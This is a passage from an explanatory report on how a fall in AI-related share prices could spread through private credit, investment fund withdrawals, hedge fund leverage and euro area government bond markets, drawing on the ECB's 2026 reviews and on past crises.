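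Newer funds offer withdrawals, usually to attract wealthy individuals. In the United States, many business development companies, which lend mainly to small and medium-sized firms, let investors withdraw money every quarter based on the manager's estimate of the loans' value. In early 2026, investors worried about software made large withdrawal requests. Some funds paid in full, while others paid only up to a contractual limit. The ECB noted in May that the requests often pushed funds to those limits. The limits spare a fund from having to sell its loans in a hurry, but they can also encourage investors to ask for their money before others do.

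Insurers and pension funds can also need cash suddenly. In 2023 the Italian insurance supervisor temporarily stopped customers of the life insurer Eurovita from cashing in their policies, after higher interest rates had made other savings more attractive. A private credit fund may also call for money that a pension fund has promised but not yet paid. If that happened during a slump, the pension fund would have to sell other assets, most likely shares or government bonds. These risks are real but affect only some investors, whereas almost everyone who mattered in 2007 depended on short-term loans.

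Private credit most resembles subprime in the uncertainty about who would bear the losses. In August 2007 BNP Paribas froze three investment funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities, and banks became afraid to lend to each other. Private credit has no market prices, and even its size in Europe is unclear. Managers based in the euro area ran about €100 billion of private credit funds in 2025, but funds registered in Luxembourg alone held €365 billion at the end of 2022. Europe's insurance regulator put insurers' exposure at 5.1% of assets, and Cera and colleagues reduced this to 2.3%, largely by leaving out mortgages. The bank figure covers only 12 banks and only money that borrowers have already drawn.

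Doubts about losses are less dangerous when investors can't withdraw their money. The most likely result in private credit is a slow contraction, in which investors stop committing new money and funds stop lending, with far fewer panic sales than in 2007–08. This could affect European companies that have nothing to do with AI, because about 70% of the private credit they receive comes from funds outside the euro area. If American funds lost money on data centres, a mid-sized company in Europe might be unable to replace a loan that falls due. Private credit is still small in Europe compared with bank lending, so a healthy company could probably borrow from a bank instead, but banks might refuse to lend to a heavily indebted one.

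### What had changed by November

In May the ECB worried mostly about what AI might do to software companies and the funds that had lent to them, but in November it worried about the debts of the AI companies themselves. The May foreword said that private markets were not a systemic concern for the euro area but needed close monitoring. The November foreword didn't mention private markets.

The May stress exercise therefore matches the November warning only loosely. It assumed that the heaviest defaults would be among software companies, as one would expect if AI succeeded. An exercise based on the November warning would have data-centre borrowers default while shares fell. Insurers' direct losses might still be small, but they would grow with the number of data centres that private credit financed. Vujčić's figure of $5.5 trillion for investment by leading US technology companies suggests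 that this number could be large. The figure covers more than data centres, so it isn't directly comparable with the $3 trillion in the May feature. But if private credit provided 30% of it, the sum would be $1.65 trillion, more than the entire US private credit market at the end of 2024.

Central banks' rate increases also hurt private credit borrowers. Companies with floating-rate loans pay more almost immediately, and many were already struggling with their interest bills.

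Insurers and pension funds have coped better with higher rates, and the November Review found that they had withstood rising yields and volatile markets. A promise to pay €100 in 20 years costs about €55 today if safe investments yield 3%, but only €46 if they yield 4%. When yields rise, the value of what these institutions owe therefore falls along with the value of their bonds. If an AI crash weakened the economy and pushed yields down, pension promises would become more expensive just as shares were falling. A pension fund that held shares and private loans instead of long-term bonds would have little to offset the loss.

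## Investment funds: withdrawals and forced sales

Most investment funds, unlike traditional private credit funds, let investors withdraw their money on any working day. They also publish a price every day, so savers see a loss on AI shares almost at once and can act on it. Vujčić said in Frankfurt that an abrupt repricing and large losses could lead to "a surge in investment fund redemptions" (withdrawals by investors) and raise the risk of forced sales, Morningstar reported.

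When a fund's assets fall in price, the fund necessarily loses value. Withdrawals may not follow if investors stay calm, and a fund with enough cash can pay those who leave without being forced to sell assets.

### How withdrawals turn into sales

A fund has a liquidity mismatch if it promises to repay investors faster than it can sell its assets without moving prices. A fund that owns Nvidia shares has hardly any mismatch, because investors trade billions of dollars' worth of them every day. But the Stuttgart machine-tool maker's bond may go weeks without a trade, so a fund that owns it and lets investors withdraw their money on any day has a large mismatch.

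Funds keep some cash to meet withdrawals. Suppose a fund holds €10 in cash and €90 in securities. The securities then fall by 20% to €72, leaving the fund worth €82. The table shows what happens if investors then withdraw 15% or 30% of that €82.

| | 15% withdraw | 30% withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Owed to those who leave | €12.30 | €24.60 |
| Paid from cash | €10 | €10 |
| Paid from sales | €2.30 | €14.60 |
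| Proportion of securities sold | 3% | 20% |

The fund could meet withdrawals of up to about 12% from its cash, without selling anything. Withdrawals double between the two columns, but sales rise more than sixfold, because the cash covers most of the smaller withdrawal and well under half of the larger one. Funds may therefore cope easily with several bad months and then have to sell a lot in a month that is only slightly worse.

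In the table, the manager spends all the cash, which would leave nothing for the next day's withdrawals. To keep the same proportion of cash, the manager would have to sell €21.60 of securities in the second case. The economists Stephen Morris, Ilhyock Shim and Hyun Song Shin studied bond funds around the world and found that managers facing withdrawals usually built up cash instead of running it down, especially if their bonds were hard to sell. A cash buffer may therefore prevent fewer sales than its size suggests.

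Leverage can also use up the buffer. Ordinary European retail funds can borrow very little, but they can enlarge their bets with derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. When such a bet loses money, the other party usually demands cash as security. If the fund in the table had to hand over €4 in cash before any investor left, a 15% withdrawal would force it to sell €6.30 of securities instead of €2.30.

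### Why it can pay to leave first

A fund normally pays departing investors a price based on the latest value of its assets, then sells assets over the following days. If the sales bring in less than that value, the investors who stayed bear the difference.

Suppose the fund in the table has 100 shares, each worth 82 cents after the fall, and investors redeem 30 of them. The fund owes these investors €24.60 and has to raise €14.60 of it by selling securities. In a stressed market, it gets only 95% of the value it had recorded for them, so it has to sell €15.37 worth, which costs the remaining investors €0.77. Their shares are now worth 80.9 cents each, compared with the 82 cents paid to those who left.

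A difference of just over 1% would give a long-term saver little reason to withdraw. But if the fund could sell its assets for only 80% of their stated value, the remaining shares would be worth 76.8 cents, over 6% less than the leavers received. The incentive to leave first is therefore strong in funds that own rarely traded bonds or loans and negligible in funds that own shares in large listed companies. Withdrawals can also lead to more withdrawals, because savers who would otherwise have stayed may leave if they learn that others are about to.

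Professional investors are more likely than ordinary savers to make this calculation, but they can also reduce the problem. An investor that owns a large part of a fund knows that withdrawing quickly would lower the price it receives for the rest of its holding. Qi Chen, Itay Goldstein and Wei Jiang found in 2010 that poor performance led to larger withdrawals from US stock funds with hard-to-sell shares than from other stock funds, and that this difference was much smaller in funds with mainly large investors.

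### How one fund's sales hurt another

A second fund also starts with €10 of cash and €90 of the same securities, and none of its investors has left. If sales by other funds push prices down by another 5%, its securities fall from €72 to €68.40, and its investors' loss grows from 18% to 21.6%. The extra loss may lead some of them to leave, and the second fund then has to sell too.

Whether this spiral dies out depends on how much each fall in prices adds to the next. Call r the extra fall, in percentage points, that follows from every one-point fall. Then:

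total fall = initial fall / (1 − r)

r = withdrawals per point of loss × funds' share of the market × price effect of selling 1% of the market

Suppose investors withdraw 0.5% of their money for each 1% they lose, funds own a fifth of the market, and selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 1%. Then r is 0.1, and an initial fall of 20% grows to 22.2%. If funds own three-fifths of the market, r is 0.3 and the total fall is 28.6%. These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out cash buffers and investors who buy when prices drop. But the example shows why supervisors care about how much of a market funds own, as well as how readily investors withdraw after losses.

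Joshua Coval and Erik Stafford found in 2007 that when many funds with large withdrawals sold the same American share, its price fell well below what it otherwise would have been and took many months to recover. The recovery suggests that the funds sold because they needed cash, not because they had learned anything bad about the companies. An investor who could wait lost nothing in the end, but a company that needed to raise money in those months would have suffered.

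### What the ECB found about euro area funds

Funds had increased their holdings of both AI shares and AI bonds, according to Colliander's report of the speech. In its November Review, the ECB concluded that non-banks remained vulnerable to several kinds of asset losing value at the same time. It also warned that rising leverage and redemption pressures could expose weaknesses in investment funds' liquidity.

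This warning is sharper than those in the previous two Reviews because the ECB now sees rising pressure to withdraw, as well as funds that are badly prepared for withdrawals. In November 2025 the ECB expected non-banks to lose money if AI companies' earnings disappointed, because non-banks' American holdings were large and concentrated. It also said that liquidity mismatches in open-ended funds, which investors can leave at any time, could make market stress worse. In its briefing slides for the May 2026 Review, the ECB still saw weaknesses in non-banks' liquidity that could make markets disorderly, and added that non-banks could lose on exchange rates as well as on their American assets.

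Cyprus Mail's *technology sector valuations raise concerns for euro area investors* (2026) reported in June that household ownership of funds was growing rapidly, and that the funds holding highly valued shares had limited cash and some leverage.

Hedge funds can be forced to sell even when no investors withdraw money, because their lenders may want repayment first. Their gross assets, which include what they buy with borrowed money, rose from $3.9 trillion in early 2013 to $12.6 trillion in early 2026, according to a chart in *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks* (Peck, 2026). They invest borrowed money in both AI shares and US government bonds. Nordqvist (2026) explained in *Crowded hedge fund trades can deepen market falls, IMF research finds* that hedge funds often buy what others want to sell in ordinary times, but many of them may cut similar positions together in a shock.

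One AI fund got into this kind of trouble in July 2026. The American hedge fund Situational Awareness had lost heavily on AI shares and was reportedly selling holdings to free up capital, according to the Swedish news report *AI-jättefond i kris* (Jacobs, 2026). Citadel, a much larger hedge fund firm, bought the fund's listed holdings. In the company blog post *Situational Awareness and the Impending Market Volatility*, Gryc (2026) blamed leverage and concentration across AI shares in general, and argued that the same forces had earlier driven the fund's gains. Gryc expected much more volatility in the following months.

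The Bank of England found that wider markets had been little affected since July, which suggests that this sale did not set off a spiral. A single buyer with plenty of money took the shares, so the fund didn't have to sell them in a falling market. If many funds had to sell the same shares at once, there might be no such buyer, or only one that demanded a very low price. The episode is good evidence that losses on AI can force a leveraged fund to sell, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if investors withdrew from thousands of ordinary funds.

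### Why funds sell assets that have not fallen

A fund that needs cash by the next day usually loses less money by selling assets that still have plenty of buyers than by selling the asset that caused the loss. The price of that asset has just dropped, few buyers want it, and the manager may believe it will recover.

Suppose a bond fund has €20 of AI companies' bonds, €50 of other companies' bonds and €30 of government bonds. The AI bonds fall by 30%, which leaves the fund with €94, and investors then withdraw a fifth of it, or €18.80. If selling quickly means accepting 10% below the stated price for AI bonds, 2% below for other companies' bonds and 0.1% below for government bonds, the fund will sell government bonds. It keeps all its AI bonds, so the loss on them spreads first to the government bond market.

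The withdrawals leave the fund riskier, because government bonds now make up only 15% of it, down from 32%. If investors withdraw another fifth of the money, the fund needs €15 but has only about €11 of government bonds, so it must start selling other companies' bonds, including the one from Stuttgart.

Some managers sell a little of everything instead, which is fairer to the investors who stay. Hao Jiang, Dan Li and Ashley Wang found that US corporate bond funds tended to use cash and government bonds to meet withdrawals in calm periods, but sold easy-to-sell and hard-to-sell assets in proportion to their holdings when markets were volatile. Proportional selling would put immediate pressure on the Stuttgart bond and less pressure on government bonds. Either way, funds would sell some bonds issued by companies and governments that have nothing to do with AI.

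Mixed funds, which own both shares and bonds, can pass on a loss even if nobody withdraws. If a €100 fund aims to keep 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, and its shares fall by 20%, the shares drop from €60 to €48 and the fund is worth €88. To get back to 60%, it has to sell €4.80 of bonds and buy shares with the money. This rebalancing reduces the original loss by supporting the price of the fallen shares, but it spreads some of the loss to bonds.

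### March 2020

The best recent test of this channel came in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread around the world. Share prices collapsed, and investors then began to withdraw money from funds that owned much safer assets. Antonio Falato, Itay Goldstein and Ali Hortaçsu found that the average US corporate bond fund lost about 10% of its assets to withdrawals during February and March. The average fund had lost about 2.2% in the worst phase of the 2013 "taper tantrum", when the Federal Reserve's plan to buy fewer bonds alarmed investors. Withdrawals in 2020 were heaviest from funds whose bonds were hard to sell, as one would expect if investors were trying to get out before others did.

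Yiming Ma, Kairong Xiao and Yao Zeng found that bond funds sold what they could, starting with US government bonds and high-quality corporate bonds, which normally hold up best in a panic. The ten-year US government yield rose from about 0.5% to about 1.2% in nine days in mid-March, while shares were still falling. Bond funds' sales were only part of the reason, since foreign investors and leveraged hedge funds also sold heavily. In Europe, dozens of funds suspended withdrawals, in some cases because their managers could no longer value their assets.

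Central banks stopped the spiral, so it is not known how far it would have gone. The ECB announced €750 billion of bond purchases on 18 March, and five days later the Federal Reserve said it would buy corporate bonds for the first time. Investors soon began to put money back into bond funds. Prices recovered quickly after the announcements, so a shortage of buyers had probably caused much of the fall.

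March 2020 is strong evidence that the later steps in Vujčić's sequence can happen within days. It is a less reliable guide to how likely they would be after a fall in AI shares. The pandemic cut the income of airlines, shops and factories at once, so investors had good reason to doubt almost every company's bonds, and many companies withdrew money to pay their bills. Bad news about AI would not give investors a comparable reason to doubt a supermarket chain's bonds. On the other hand, central banks could buy bonds in March 2020 without contradicting their other policies, whereas in late 2026 they were raising interest rates.

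### How investors react to losses

Investors in bond funds tend to leave after losses more readily than investors in stock funds. In a 2017 study of US corporate bond funds, Goldstein, Jiang and David Ng found that outflows after bad performance were larger than inflows after equally good performance. In stock funds, investors rushed into the best performers but were slow to leave the worst. Bond investors were more likely to leave when the fund's bonds, or the market as a whole, were hard to trade. One plausible reason bond investors leave more readily than stock investors is that they gain more from leaving first.

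This research is mostly about why investors leave one fund rather than another, and someone who switches stock funds takes no money out of the stock market. An AI crash would hit nearly all stock funds together, so withdrawals in earlier crashes are a better guide. In October 2008 the 500 leading US-listed companies lost about 17% of their value, and investors withdrew less than 2% of the money in US stock funds that month.

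The 2008 figures imply withdrawals of roughly 0.1% for each 1% of loss. The effect of sales on that scale depends on how easily the market absorbs them, which economists disagree about. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimate that moving money worth 1% of the US stock market out of shares lowers prices by about 5%, much more than textbook theory implies. If funds own 30% of the market, r is 0.1 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.15, and forced sales would deepen a 20% fall to about 23.5%.

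The funds with the most AI risk are not the ones most prone to a rush of withdrawals, which complicates the ECB's argument. If AI companies made up 35% of a stock index and fell by 40%, as in the earlier illustration, a fund that tracked the index would lose 14%. But it owns shares that it can sell in minutes, and most of its investors would probably stay. A euro corporate bond fund is more vulnerable to a rush, but it would lose only about 0.12% if hyperscalers' bonds fell by 10%, and a loss that small is unlikely to make anyone leave.

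Withdrawals would therefore do serious damage in Europe only if the fear spread from stock funds to bond funds. That could happen if credit spreads widened for every company, as an earlier section described, or if mixed funds and hedge funds sold enough bonds to cause losses in ordinary bond funds. The risk would increase as hyperscalers' share of bond indices grew. Rising government yields could also contribute. A bond fund with a duration of 5 loses about 5% if yields rise by one percentage point, over 40 times its loss on hyperscalers' bonds in the example. If bond fund investors had already lost that much when AI shares fell, it would probably take less to make them withdraw.

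### What could stop the sales

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange. A saver who wants to leave sells their shares to another investor, so the fund doesn't have to pay anyone or sell anything. If many savers sell at once, the ETF's price drops below the value of its holdings, and the sellers bear the cost. In March 2020 some of the biggest American bond ETFs traded about 5% below the stated value of their bonds. This discount gave savers less reason to rush, because anyone who left early got a poor price.

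ETFs don't remove the selling pressure completely. When ETF shares trade far enough below the value of the underlying securities, a specialised dealer can buy the shares, exchange them with the fund for those securities, and sell the securities at a profit. The dealer then sells much the same shares or bonds as an ordinary fund would have, but can usually choose when to sell.

Managers of ordinary funds can also protect themselves by charging departing investors a fee that reflects the cost of selling, or by adjusting the fund's price for the same purpose. In the earlier example, a fee of about 3% would have covered the €0.77 that the leavers cost those who stayed. Managers can also impose a gate, which limits how much investors can withdraw in a given period. *Liquidity Management Tools in Investment Funds* (Pang and Soni, 2026) examined models in which fees shifted costs to investors and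 gates could reduce forced selling.

A gate of 10% a month would limit the fund with €82 to paying out €8.20 in the first month, even if investors asked for €24.60. It could pay this entirely from its cash. If prices didn't change and investors still wanted to leave in the second month, it would pay out about €7.40 and have to sell about €5.60 of securities. That is less than half of the €14.60 it would have had to sell immediately without the gate, and the panic might be over by then.

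But investors who expect a gate may rush to withdraw before it is imposed, as with the withdrawal limits of some private credit funds. Goldstein and Zeng described conditions close to a run in such funds in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds Are in Fragile Territory* (2026). Many investors had asked for their money and too few new ones were replacing them, while the loans were hard to sell and bank borrowing was expensive. A gate can also shift sales to other funds, since a pension fund that can't get cash from one fund will take it from another.

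Hedge funds could now sell a record proportion of their assets within a day, according to *Hedge fund portfolio liquidity hits record $13.8 trillion* (Walker, 2026). This makes them better prepared in one respect, but their short-term borrowing has risen too. Short-term lenders can refuse to renew their loans as quickly as a fund can sell its assets, and an asset that one fund can sell in a day may take much longer to sell if every fund tries at once. For ordinary funds, Vujčić proposes bringing withdrawal terms closer to the time it takes to sell their assets.

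## Government bonds: whether they would cushion the fall or join it

When share prices fall sharply, investors usually buy government bonds, a move economists call a flight to safety. This raises bond prices and lowers yields, so a saver who owns both shares and bonds loses less than one who owns only shares. During the dotcom crash, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from more than 6.5% in January 2000 to about 4% at the end of 2002, so their owners made money while technology shares collapsed.

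The ECB fears that government bonds could fall along with AI shares instead of cushioning the losses. This is the most debatable step in its argument, because bad news about AI would normally raise government bond prices. It would reduce spending and therefore inflation, giving central banks less reason to raise interest rates.

Japanese government bonds rose in price during a small fall in AI shares in November 2026, as bonds usually do when shares fall. The ten-year yield dropped from nearly 2.9% in the middle of the month to around 2.6% as AI and chip shares retreated, according to *JGB 10-Year Yields Slip Toward 2.6% as 40-Year Yields Lag* (Gehrke, 2026). Swings in US interest rates also played a part, so the episode is only weak evidence that bonds would cushion a fall in AI shares. The 40-year yield fell much less, which suggests that investors were still wary of lending to the Japanese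 government for so long.

### When yields can rise in a slump

The yield on a government bond has roughly three parts:

yield ≈ expected average short-term interest rate + term premium + default premium

A government bond's yield combines the short-term rates investors expect the central bank to set, a term premium for tying up their money, and a default premium for the risk that the government won't repay in full. An AI slump would probably lower expected short-term rates, so yields would rise only if the two premiums together rose by more than expected rates fell.

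Euro area countries share one central bank, so expected short-term rates are the same for all of them, but their premiums can differ a lot. The table shows invented changes, in percentage points, for two countries whose bonds have a duration of 8.

| | Low-debt country | High-debt country |
|---|---|---|
| Expected short-term rates | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Term premium | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Default premium | 0 | +0.85 |
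| Yield | −0.60 | +0.25 |
| Change in bond price | +4.8% | −2% |

The same slump could therefore raise the price of German bonds and lower the price of a heavily indebted country's bonds. A saver with €60 in shares and €40 in bonds would lose €18 on the shares if they fell by 30%. Gains on a low-debt country's bonds would reduce the total loss to about €16, while losses on a high-debt country's bonds would increase it to almost €19. The gains would offset only about a tenth of the loss on shares in this example. A fall in government bond prices would matter more for its other effects, because governments would pay more to borrow and investors who had pledged the bonds as security for loans would need to find cash.

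Inflation can stop expected short-term rates from falling. In 2022, US shares lost nearly a fifth of their value and US government bonds lost about an eighth, because central banks were raising rates quickly to bring inflation down. Markets also expected further rate increases in November 2026, though conditions were milder than in 2022.

However, those expectations also give yields room to fall. A central bank can help bondholders without cutting rates, by raising them less than investors had expected. Germany's ten-year yield was below zero in early 2020, but it was 3.32% at the end of August 2026, the highest since 2011, according to Euractiv's *L’afflux d’obligations tech américaines pourrait faire grimper les coûts d’emprunt en Europe*. German bonds could therefore gain much more in an AI slump than they could have in the pandemic.

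### Competition for capital during the boom

Governments and AI companies both want long-term loans, often from the same insurers, pension funds and foreign investors. AI borrowing could therefore crowd out governments as well as other companies, a possibility that Vujčić raised in Frankfurt.

The ECB's blog post of 31 August found no sign of this in the euro area yet, as Euractiv noted. The mechanical selling by index funds that it described would affect government bonds only through funds that track a mix of government and corporate bonds, since a fund that tracks only corporate bonds has no government bonds to sell. German yields peaked on the day the post appeared, but Euractiv attributed this to the war with Iran and expectations of higher ECB rates.

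AI borrowing is probably too small to explain much of the rise in euro area yields. The five hyperscalers' euro bonds total about €40 billion, equal to about 0.3% of the more than €13 trillion that euro area governments owe.

Competition for investors' money could be stronger in the United States. AI-related borrowers there had issued more than $680 billion of debt by October, compared with a federal deficit of nearly $2 trillion a year. Some of that debt replaced old debt, so the competition is somewhat weaker than this comparison implies. But if AI borrowing did push up US yields, European governments would face upward pressure on their yields too, because global investors compare the two markets. The pressure could grow, because the hyperscalers expect to need more than $1 trillion for investment by 2028, according to an estimate in Euractiv's report.

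A collapse in AI investment would ease this pressure, as it would for corporate borrowers, and some of the money that had been going into technology bonds would go to governments. The relief might take a few months, since companies with half-built data centres could still need to borrow to finish them. But competition for capital helps keep yields high before an AI crash, which is a reason to expect them to fall afterwards.

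### Weaker growth and indebted governments

A slump would hurt governments' finances by cutting tax revenue and raising benefit spending. Vujčić warned that a large fall in AI shares could reduce personal consumption in Europe by about one percentage point, according to Hedgeweek's *ECB warns hedge funds could amplify European sovereign debt volatility*.

Household spending is a little more than half of euro area GDP, so a 1% fall in it would be roughly €80 billion. That is about twenty times the €4 billion in the earlier illustration, which counted only the spending households would cut after a 30% fall in their US technology shares. Vujčić's estimate must therefore be based on a much larger loss of wealth, a stronger reaction to it, or other damage, such as lost jobs and weaker confidence.

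Governments in the euro area collect around 45 cents of every euro of GDP, so a fall of half a percent in GDP would cost them a little over 0.2% of GDP in revenue. Most could easily borrow that for a year. A long period of slow growth is more dangerous, as a standard formula shows. To keep its debt from growing faster than the economy, a government needs:

budget surplus before interest ≈ debt × (interest rate − growth rate)

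Suppose a government pays 3% interest on its debt and the economy grows by 3%, including inflation. If the government balances its budget before interest, its debt will stay at the same percentage of GDP. If growth drops to 2%, a government with debt of 60% of GDP needs a surplus before interest of 0.6% of GDP to keep that percentage steady, and one with debt of 115% needs nearly twice as much. Raising taxes or cutting spending in a slump could make the slump worse.

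Higher yields increase the interest bill slowly, because a government pays them only on new borrowing. If a tenth of the second government's debt falls due each year, a rise of one percentage point in yields costs it about 0.12% of GDP in the first year and 1.15% a year once all the old debt has been replaced. A government can therefore afford high yields for some time, but investors may look several years ahead and demand a higher default premium now.

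Vujčić said that higher borrowing costs and weak long-term growth could "rekindle concerns in highly indebted countries", Morningstar reported. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2026* (2026), he called fiscal consolidation, meaning smaller deficits, overdue. The ECB expected long-term yields to rise further in the coming years, according to Xinhua. Disappointment about AI could add to these worries by lowering forecasts of long-term growth, which are used to estimate what a government can afford.

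Something like this happened after the American housing crash. German yields fell, but Italy's ten-year yield passed 7% in November 2011. That was more than four years after the trouble began in the US mortgage market, and it followed a deep recession and expensive bank rescues. The precedent is evidence that an American crash can end in a European debt crisis, but much weaker evidence that AI shares and European government bonds would crash in the same week.

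### Who owns the bonds now

A sudden fall in government bond prices is more likely if the bonds' owners are quick to sell. For years the ECB bought government bonds whatever the price, but it has since let many of them mature without replacing them, so other investors have to own more. Vamvakidis and Wu wrote that smaller central bank holdings and greater reliance on price-sensitive investors could make yields more volatile.

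The ECB's description of these investors has become more worrying. In November 2025 it wrote that a gradual shift towards "more price-sensitive investors" would make it harder for markets to absorb a repricing of government debt. A year later the foreword referred to "news-sensitive, leveraged investors".

Price-sensitive investors refuse to buy government bonds at low yields but return when yields are high enough, which can limit a fall in prices. Leveraged investors may instead have to sell more as prices fall.

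### Repo and leveraged hedge funds

Hedge funds buy government bonds largely with money borrowed in the repo market. A repo is a short-term loan secured on a bond. The fund hands the bond to a lender, often a bank, in return for cash and promises to buy it back, perhaps the next day, for slightly more. The difference is the interest. The fund can then renew the loan for another day.

The lender usually provides a little less cash than the bond is worth, to protect itself if the price falls. This difference is called the haircut. With a 2% haircut, a fund can buy €100 of bonds with €2 of its own money and €98 of borrowed cash.

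If the bonds have a duration of 8 and their yield rises by 0.25 percentage points, they lose about 2% of their value. The loss is €2, which is everything the fund put up. In general:

rise in yield that wipes out the fund ≈ its own money as a percentage of its bonds / duration

The fund would have to start selling well before that. If the yield rises by only 0.1 points, the bonds fall to €99.20 and the fund has €1.20 of its own money left. With a 2% haircut, €1.20 supports only €60 of bonds, so unless the fund can find more cash, it has to sell €39.20 of them, almost 40%. If the lender becomes nervous and raises the haircut to 4%, the fund can keep only €30 of bonds and has to sell the other €69.20.

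Most hedge funds protect themselves against a general change in interest rates. A fund might buy €100 of French bonds and sell €100 of borrowed German bonds, hoping that the gap between the two yields will shrink. If both yields rise by 0.25 percentage points, the fund's gain on the German bonds cancels its loss on the French bonds.

A fund can still lose money on this trade in a flight to safety. Suppose bad news about AI lowers German yields by 0.3 percentage points and French yields by 0.1, and both bonds have a duration of 8. For every €100 of each bond, the fund gains €0.80 on the French bonds it owns but loses €2.40 on the German bonds it has sold short, because it will have to buy them back at a higher price. The net loss of €1.60 may force it to sell the French bonds even though their price has risen. Government bonds could therefore cushion savers in general while leveraged funds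 were selling the bonds of weaker countries.

*The footprint of hedge funds in euro area sovereign bond markets* (Schmidt, 2026), Box 7 of the November Review, examines hedge funds' presence through their repo borrowing. This approach is useful because many hedge funds are based outside the euro area but borrow from banks that must report the loans. The ECB acknowledged that hedge funds help absorb new government debt and make bonds easier to trade, according to Hedgeweek. It also warned that funds closing their positions quickly could push yields up sharply, even without a significant change in the economy or public finances. Vujčić said five large firms accounted for a substantial share of the trading.

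With such concentration, one firm's losses could move the market, but supervisors can watch five firms more easily than hundreds.

The French bond market provided a test in October 2026, when French yields rose sharply relative to German ones. Hedgeweek's *European bond market turmoil places hedge funds under scrutiny* described growing concern about hedge funds' influence after the sell-off. But short-term funding in France remained largely stable, as Hedgeweek's *French repo market remains stable despite hedge fund bond sell-off* reported, and the gap with German yields later narrowed. Hedge funds could apparently sell a lot of French debt without their lenders withdrawing. Such a withdrawal would turn a sell-off into the kind of spiral in the example.

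The October sell-off also took place amid worries about France's deficit and debt, not a crash in AI shares. An AI crash would start similar sales only if the gap between countries' yields widened or hedge funds lost so much on AI shares that they cut their bond positions too. The second is realistic because some large hedge funds own both AI shares and government bonds. Vujčić also warned more generally that leveraged trading in bond and repo markets could amplify financial instability (Jakubowski, 2026, *ECB calls for hedge fund leverage limits and tougher margin safeguards*).

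### Japanese investors

Vujčić also said Japanese investors might sell euro area government bonds. Japan's insurers, pension funds and banks bought foreign bonds for decades because Japanese bonds paid almost nothing. By September 2026, Japanese yields had reached their highest level in three decades, and the higher returns had begun to draw money home, according to Reuters' *How Japan’s bond rout is turning the tide of global capital* (2026).

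The cost of protecting against exchange-rate losses makes Japanese bonds more attractive than yields alone suggest. Suppose short-term interest rates are 2.5% in the euro area and 1% in Japan (invented figures). A Japanese insurer that buys a German bond yielding 3.3% would pay the difference between those rates, about 1.5 percentage points a year, to protect itself against a fall in the euro. That would leave 1.8%, less than the 2.6% it could earn on a Japanese bond with no currency risk.

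Japanese investors did sell a net ¥3.4 trillion of foreign long-term debt over five weeks in the autumn, according to calculations from finance ministry data in EconoTimes' *Japan’s Foreign Bond Outflow Narrows in Fifth Straight Week* (2026). More than half of this came in the week to 19 September, and sales shrank every week after that. The total covers bonds from all countries, so it doesn't show how much euro area debt these investors sold.

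Japanese investors also seem to have chosen between countries. The asset manager Sumitomo Mitsui DS sold some of its French government bonds and bought German and Japanese ones, according to a Reuters story in the newspaper Al Bayan in October. In November, wallstreetONLINE's *Japan zieht Milliarden aus den USA ab* (2026) reported that Japanese investors were moving billions out of US bonds, and Germany, Italy and Spain were benefiting. If that continues, Japanese money could lower borrowing costs in much of the euro area.

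An AI slump might also slow the return of money to Japan. Japanese yields fell when AI shares retreated in November, and lower yields at home give Japanese investors less reason to sell foreign bonds. Such sales therefore help explain why European yields might be high before a crash, but they are a weak reason to expect yields to jump during one.

### US Treasuries in April 2025

US government bonds, or Treasuries, failed to protect investors in April 2025. President Trump announced large tariffs on 2 April, and US shares lost about 12% in the next four trading days. The ten-year Treasury yield at first fell from 4.2% to about 4%, as yields normally do when shares fall, but then rose to about 4.5% by 11 April.

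The dollar also fell, although investors usually buy dollars when they are frightened. *What safe haven after the April US tariff announcement* (Baudino, Grothe and colleagues, 2025), a special feature in the ECB's November 2025 Review, examined whether US assets were losing their status as a safe haven. It called the dollar's fall a "notable deviation", because higher US yields would normally have attracted money and raised the currency.

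German yields fell during the same episode. Investors still wanted safe government bonds, but some preferred German bonds to American ones. German bonds cushioned the fall in shares for euro area savers.

Foreign investors mostly kept their American assets and bought protection against a weaker dollar, according to BIS's *The safe haven properties of US Treasuries and portfolio flows*. Buying this protection involves selling dollars for future delivery, which can push the dollar down even if no one sells bonds.

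Leveraged investors are a more likely reason for at least part of the rise in yields. BNP Paribas calculated that hedge funds held 9% of marketable US government debt in early 2025, up from 4% at the end of 2014. Their share of the Treasuries held by private foreign investors had risen from 18% to 43%. The bank linked hedge funds' growing share to more volatile yields, and pointed to their trades in March 2020 and April 2025.

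Treasuries have kept their appeal since then. In a June study, the ECB (2026) found strong demand for US assets through most of 2025 and early 2026. But it also noted that Treasury holdings kept at the New York Federal Reserve by foreign central banks and other official institutions fell by $82 billion in March 2026, to $2.7 trillion, the lowest since 2012.

The April 2025 shock differs from an AI slump in two ways. First, tariffs raise prices as well as weakening growth, so investors could not count on lower interest rates. A collapse in data-centre construction would reduce demand for chips, electricity and workers, and inflation would probably fall. Second, the US government caused the April shock, so investors had a specific reason to distrust its bonds, and the government had a way to end the panic. Trump paused most of the tariffs on 9 April, and shares rose by more than 9% that day,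 but nobody could reverse an AI slump with an announcement.

### UK government bonds in September 2022

The British crisis of 2022 began in the government bond market. On 23 September the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Within three trading days, the yield on 30-year UK government bonds rose from about 3.8% to about 5%.

To match their pension promises, many British pension funds had used repo and derivatives to hold more long-dated bonds than they could buy with their own money. Suppose such a fund has £33 of its own money, has borrowed £67 and holds £100 of bonds with a duration of 18. If yields rise by 1.2 percentage points, the bonds lose about £20 in value, leaving the fund with £80 of bonds and £13 of its own money. If its lenders let it hold no more than three times its own money in bonds, it can keep only £39 of them and must sell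 the other £41.

The fund had borrowed only two-thirds of what it invested, compared with 98% in the hedge fund example. But the prices of long-dated bonds are so sensitive to yields that it still had to sell half of what it had left. Bank of England staff later estimated that forced sales of this kind caused at least half of the fall in UK government bond prices. Higher yields had also reduced the value of the funds' pension promises, but that did not provide the cash they needed within days.

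The Bank of England announced on 28 September that it would buy long-dated bonds, and 30-year yields fell by about a percentage point that day. It bought £19.3 billion in total and sold the bonds within a few months. It was raising interest rates to fight inflation at the time, so a central bank in the ECB's position in November 2026 could also make short, limited purchases to stop forced sales. Such purchases would be easier than cutting rates to support the economy, which would conflict directly with fighting inflation.

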